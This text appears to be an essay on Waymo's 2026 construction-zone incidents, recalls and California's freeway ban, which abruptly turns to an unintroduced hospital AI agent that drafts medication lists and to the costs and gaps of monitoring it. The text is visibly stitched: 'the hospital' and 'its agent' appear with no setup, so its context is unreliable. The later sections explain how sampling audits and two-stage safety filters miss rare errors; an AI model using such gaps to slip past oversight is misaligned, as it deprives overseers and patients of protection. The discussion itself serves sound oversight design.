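NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, records six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's recall of 3,871 cars consisted of software updates, which began on 16 June. Freeway operations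 began to resume nine days later. The filing describes the changes but doesn't include a count of construction zones that the updated cars had handled correctly. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides returned gradually from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

Eight more incidents of the same kind occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the later recall documents cited in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars used freeways, to keep them away from closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo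 retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It restricted Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits but still allowed service on city streets (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers present, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's fixes.

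Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), so for freeways it has in effect returned to the first stage of California's process. Waymo filed a new recall for 4,488 cars on 19 November and, as of 30 November, had no final remedy.

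### A good average and a justified ban

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) reports that an outside study of about 50 million miles also found an advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

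The ban is consistent with these results. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show that the cars are safer there. The figures also end before the autumn incidents. Later crash figures would not have included those incidents either, because none involved a collision or an injury, according to Waymo.

The lack of collisions also doesn't show that driving into a closed lane is safe. With 11 entries and no collision, the chance of a collision per entry could plausibly be as high as 24%, even if the entries were independent. Three of the entries happened on one day and may not be independent, which makes the evidence weaker.

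One argument against the ban is that some passengers will now travel by freeway with human drivers, who may crash more. That might be true, but Waymo's published comparison doesn't test it. Restricting only freeway trips limits this risk, since people in cities can still use the service. The ban does hurt the company, which needs freeways for airport trips, as Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out while welcoming the firmer approach, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

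The case is a better model for withdrawing permission than for restoring it. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV's public statements don't give a number of closures the cars must pass or a maximum failure rate.

A number would help, because Waymo's fixes have failed before. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected cars had received new software. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the software worked, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Waymo also issued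 a recall over flooded roads. NHTSA records that every car affected by that recall had tighter weather limits by 20 April 2026, but in May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

The hospital should therefore test whether a fix works. If its agent had left out a blood thinner whose dose changed during the patient's stay, pharmacists could write 59 new cases of that kind. Success on all 59 would support a reliability of at least 95% on such cases. The agent could then return to use with a pharmacist reviewing every list. It could send lists without review again only after its results at that stage had met a target set in advance.

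### What monitoring costs and what it misses

The hospital's weekly audit takes about 17 hours of a pharmacist's time. Software monitoring also costs money, and the Partnership on AI warns that it can cost about as much as running the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen add the expense of storing records of everything an agent does and having people judge the alerts. They also report that 71% of analysts in computer security monitoring centres, where thousands of alerts arrive each day, suffer burnout.

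Srikumar and Nguyen also describe how Anthropic reduced the extra computing needed for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%, by running a simple check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flagged. The hospital could similarly have simple software compare every list with the patient's records and alert a pharmacist if a high-risk drug was missing. This approach depends on the first check, because anything it fails to flag does not get the second.

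Sampling also saves money. Network engineers may record only one packet in every 1,000, which is enough to measure traffic but a poor way to find rare disasters. The hospital's audit covers a much larger share, 50 of 200 unreviewed lists a week, but would still miss three severe errors for each one it found. If the agent made one severe error per 500 unreviewed lists, twice the limit, the audit would take ten weeks on average to find the first. By then, about four patients would have gone home with a dangerous list. There would also be a 7% chance that the audit found no severe errors in six months.

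Srikumar and Nguyen argue against restricting what agents can do instead of monitoring them, because restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, while monitoring can reveal others. Monitoring helps with failures that happen often enough to appear in a sample or that leave time to react. But an audit may come after a patient has taken a single wrong dose of a blood thinner, so the hospital has to keep the second pharmacist's check before the list goes out.
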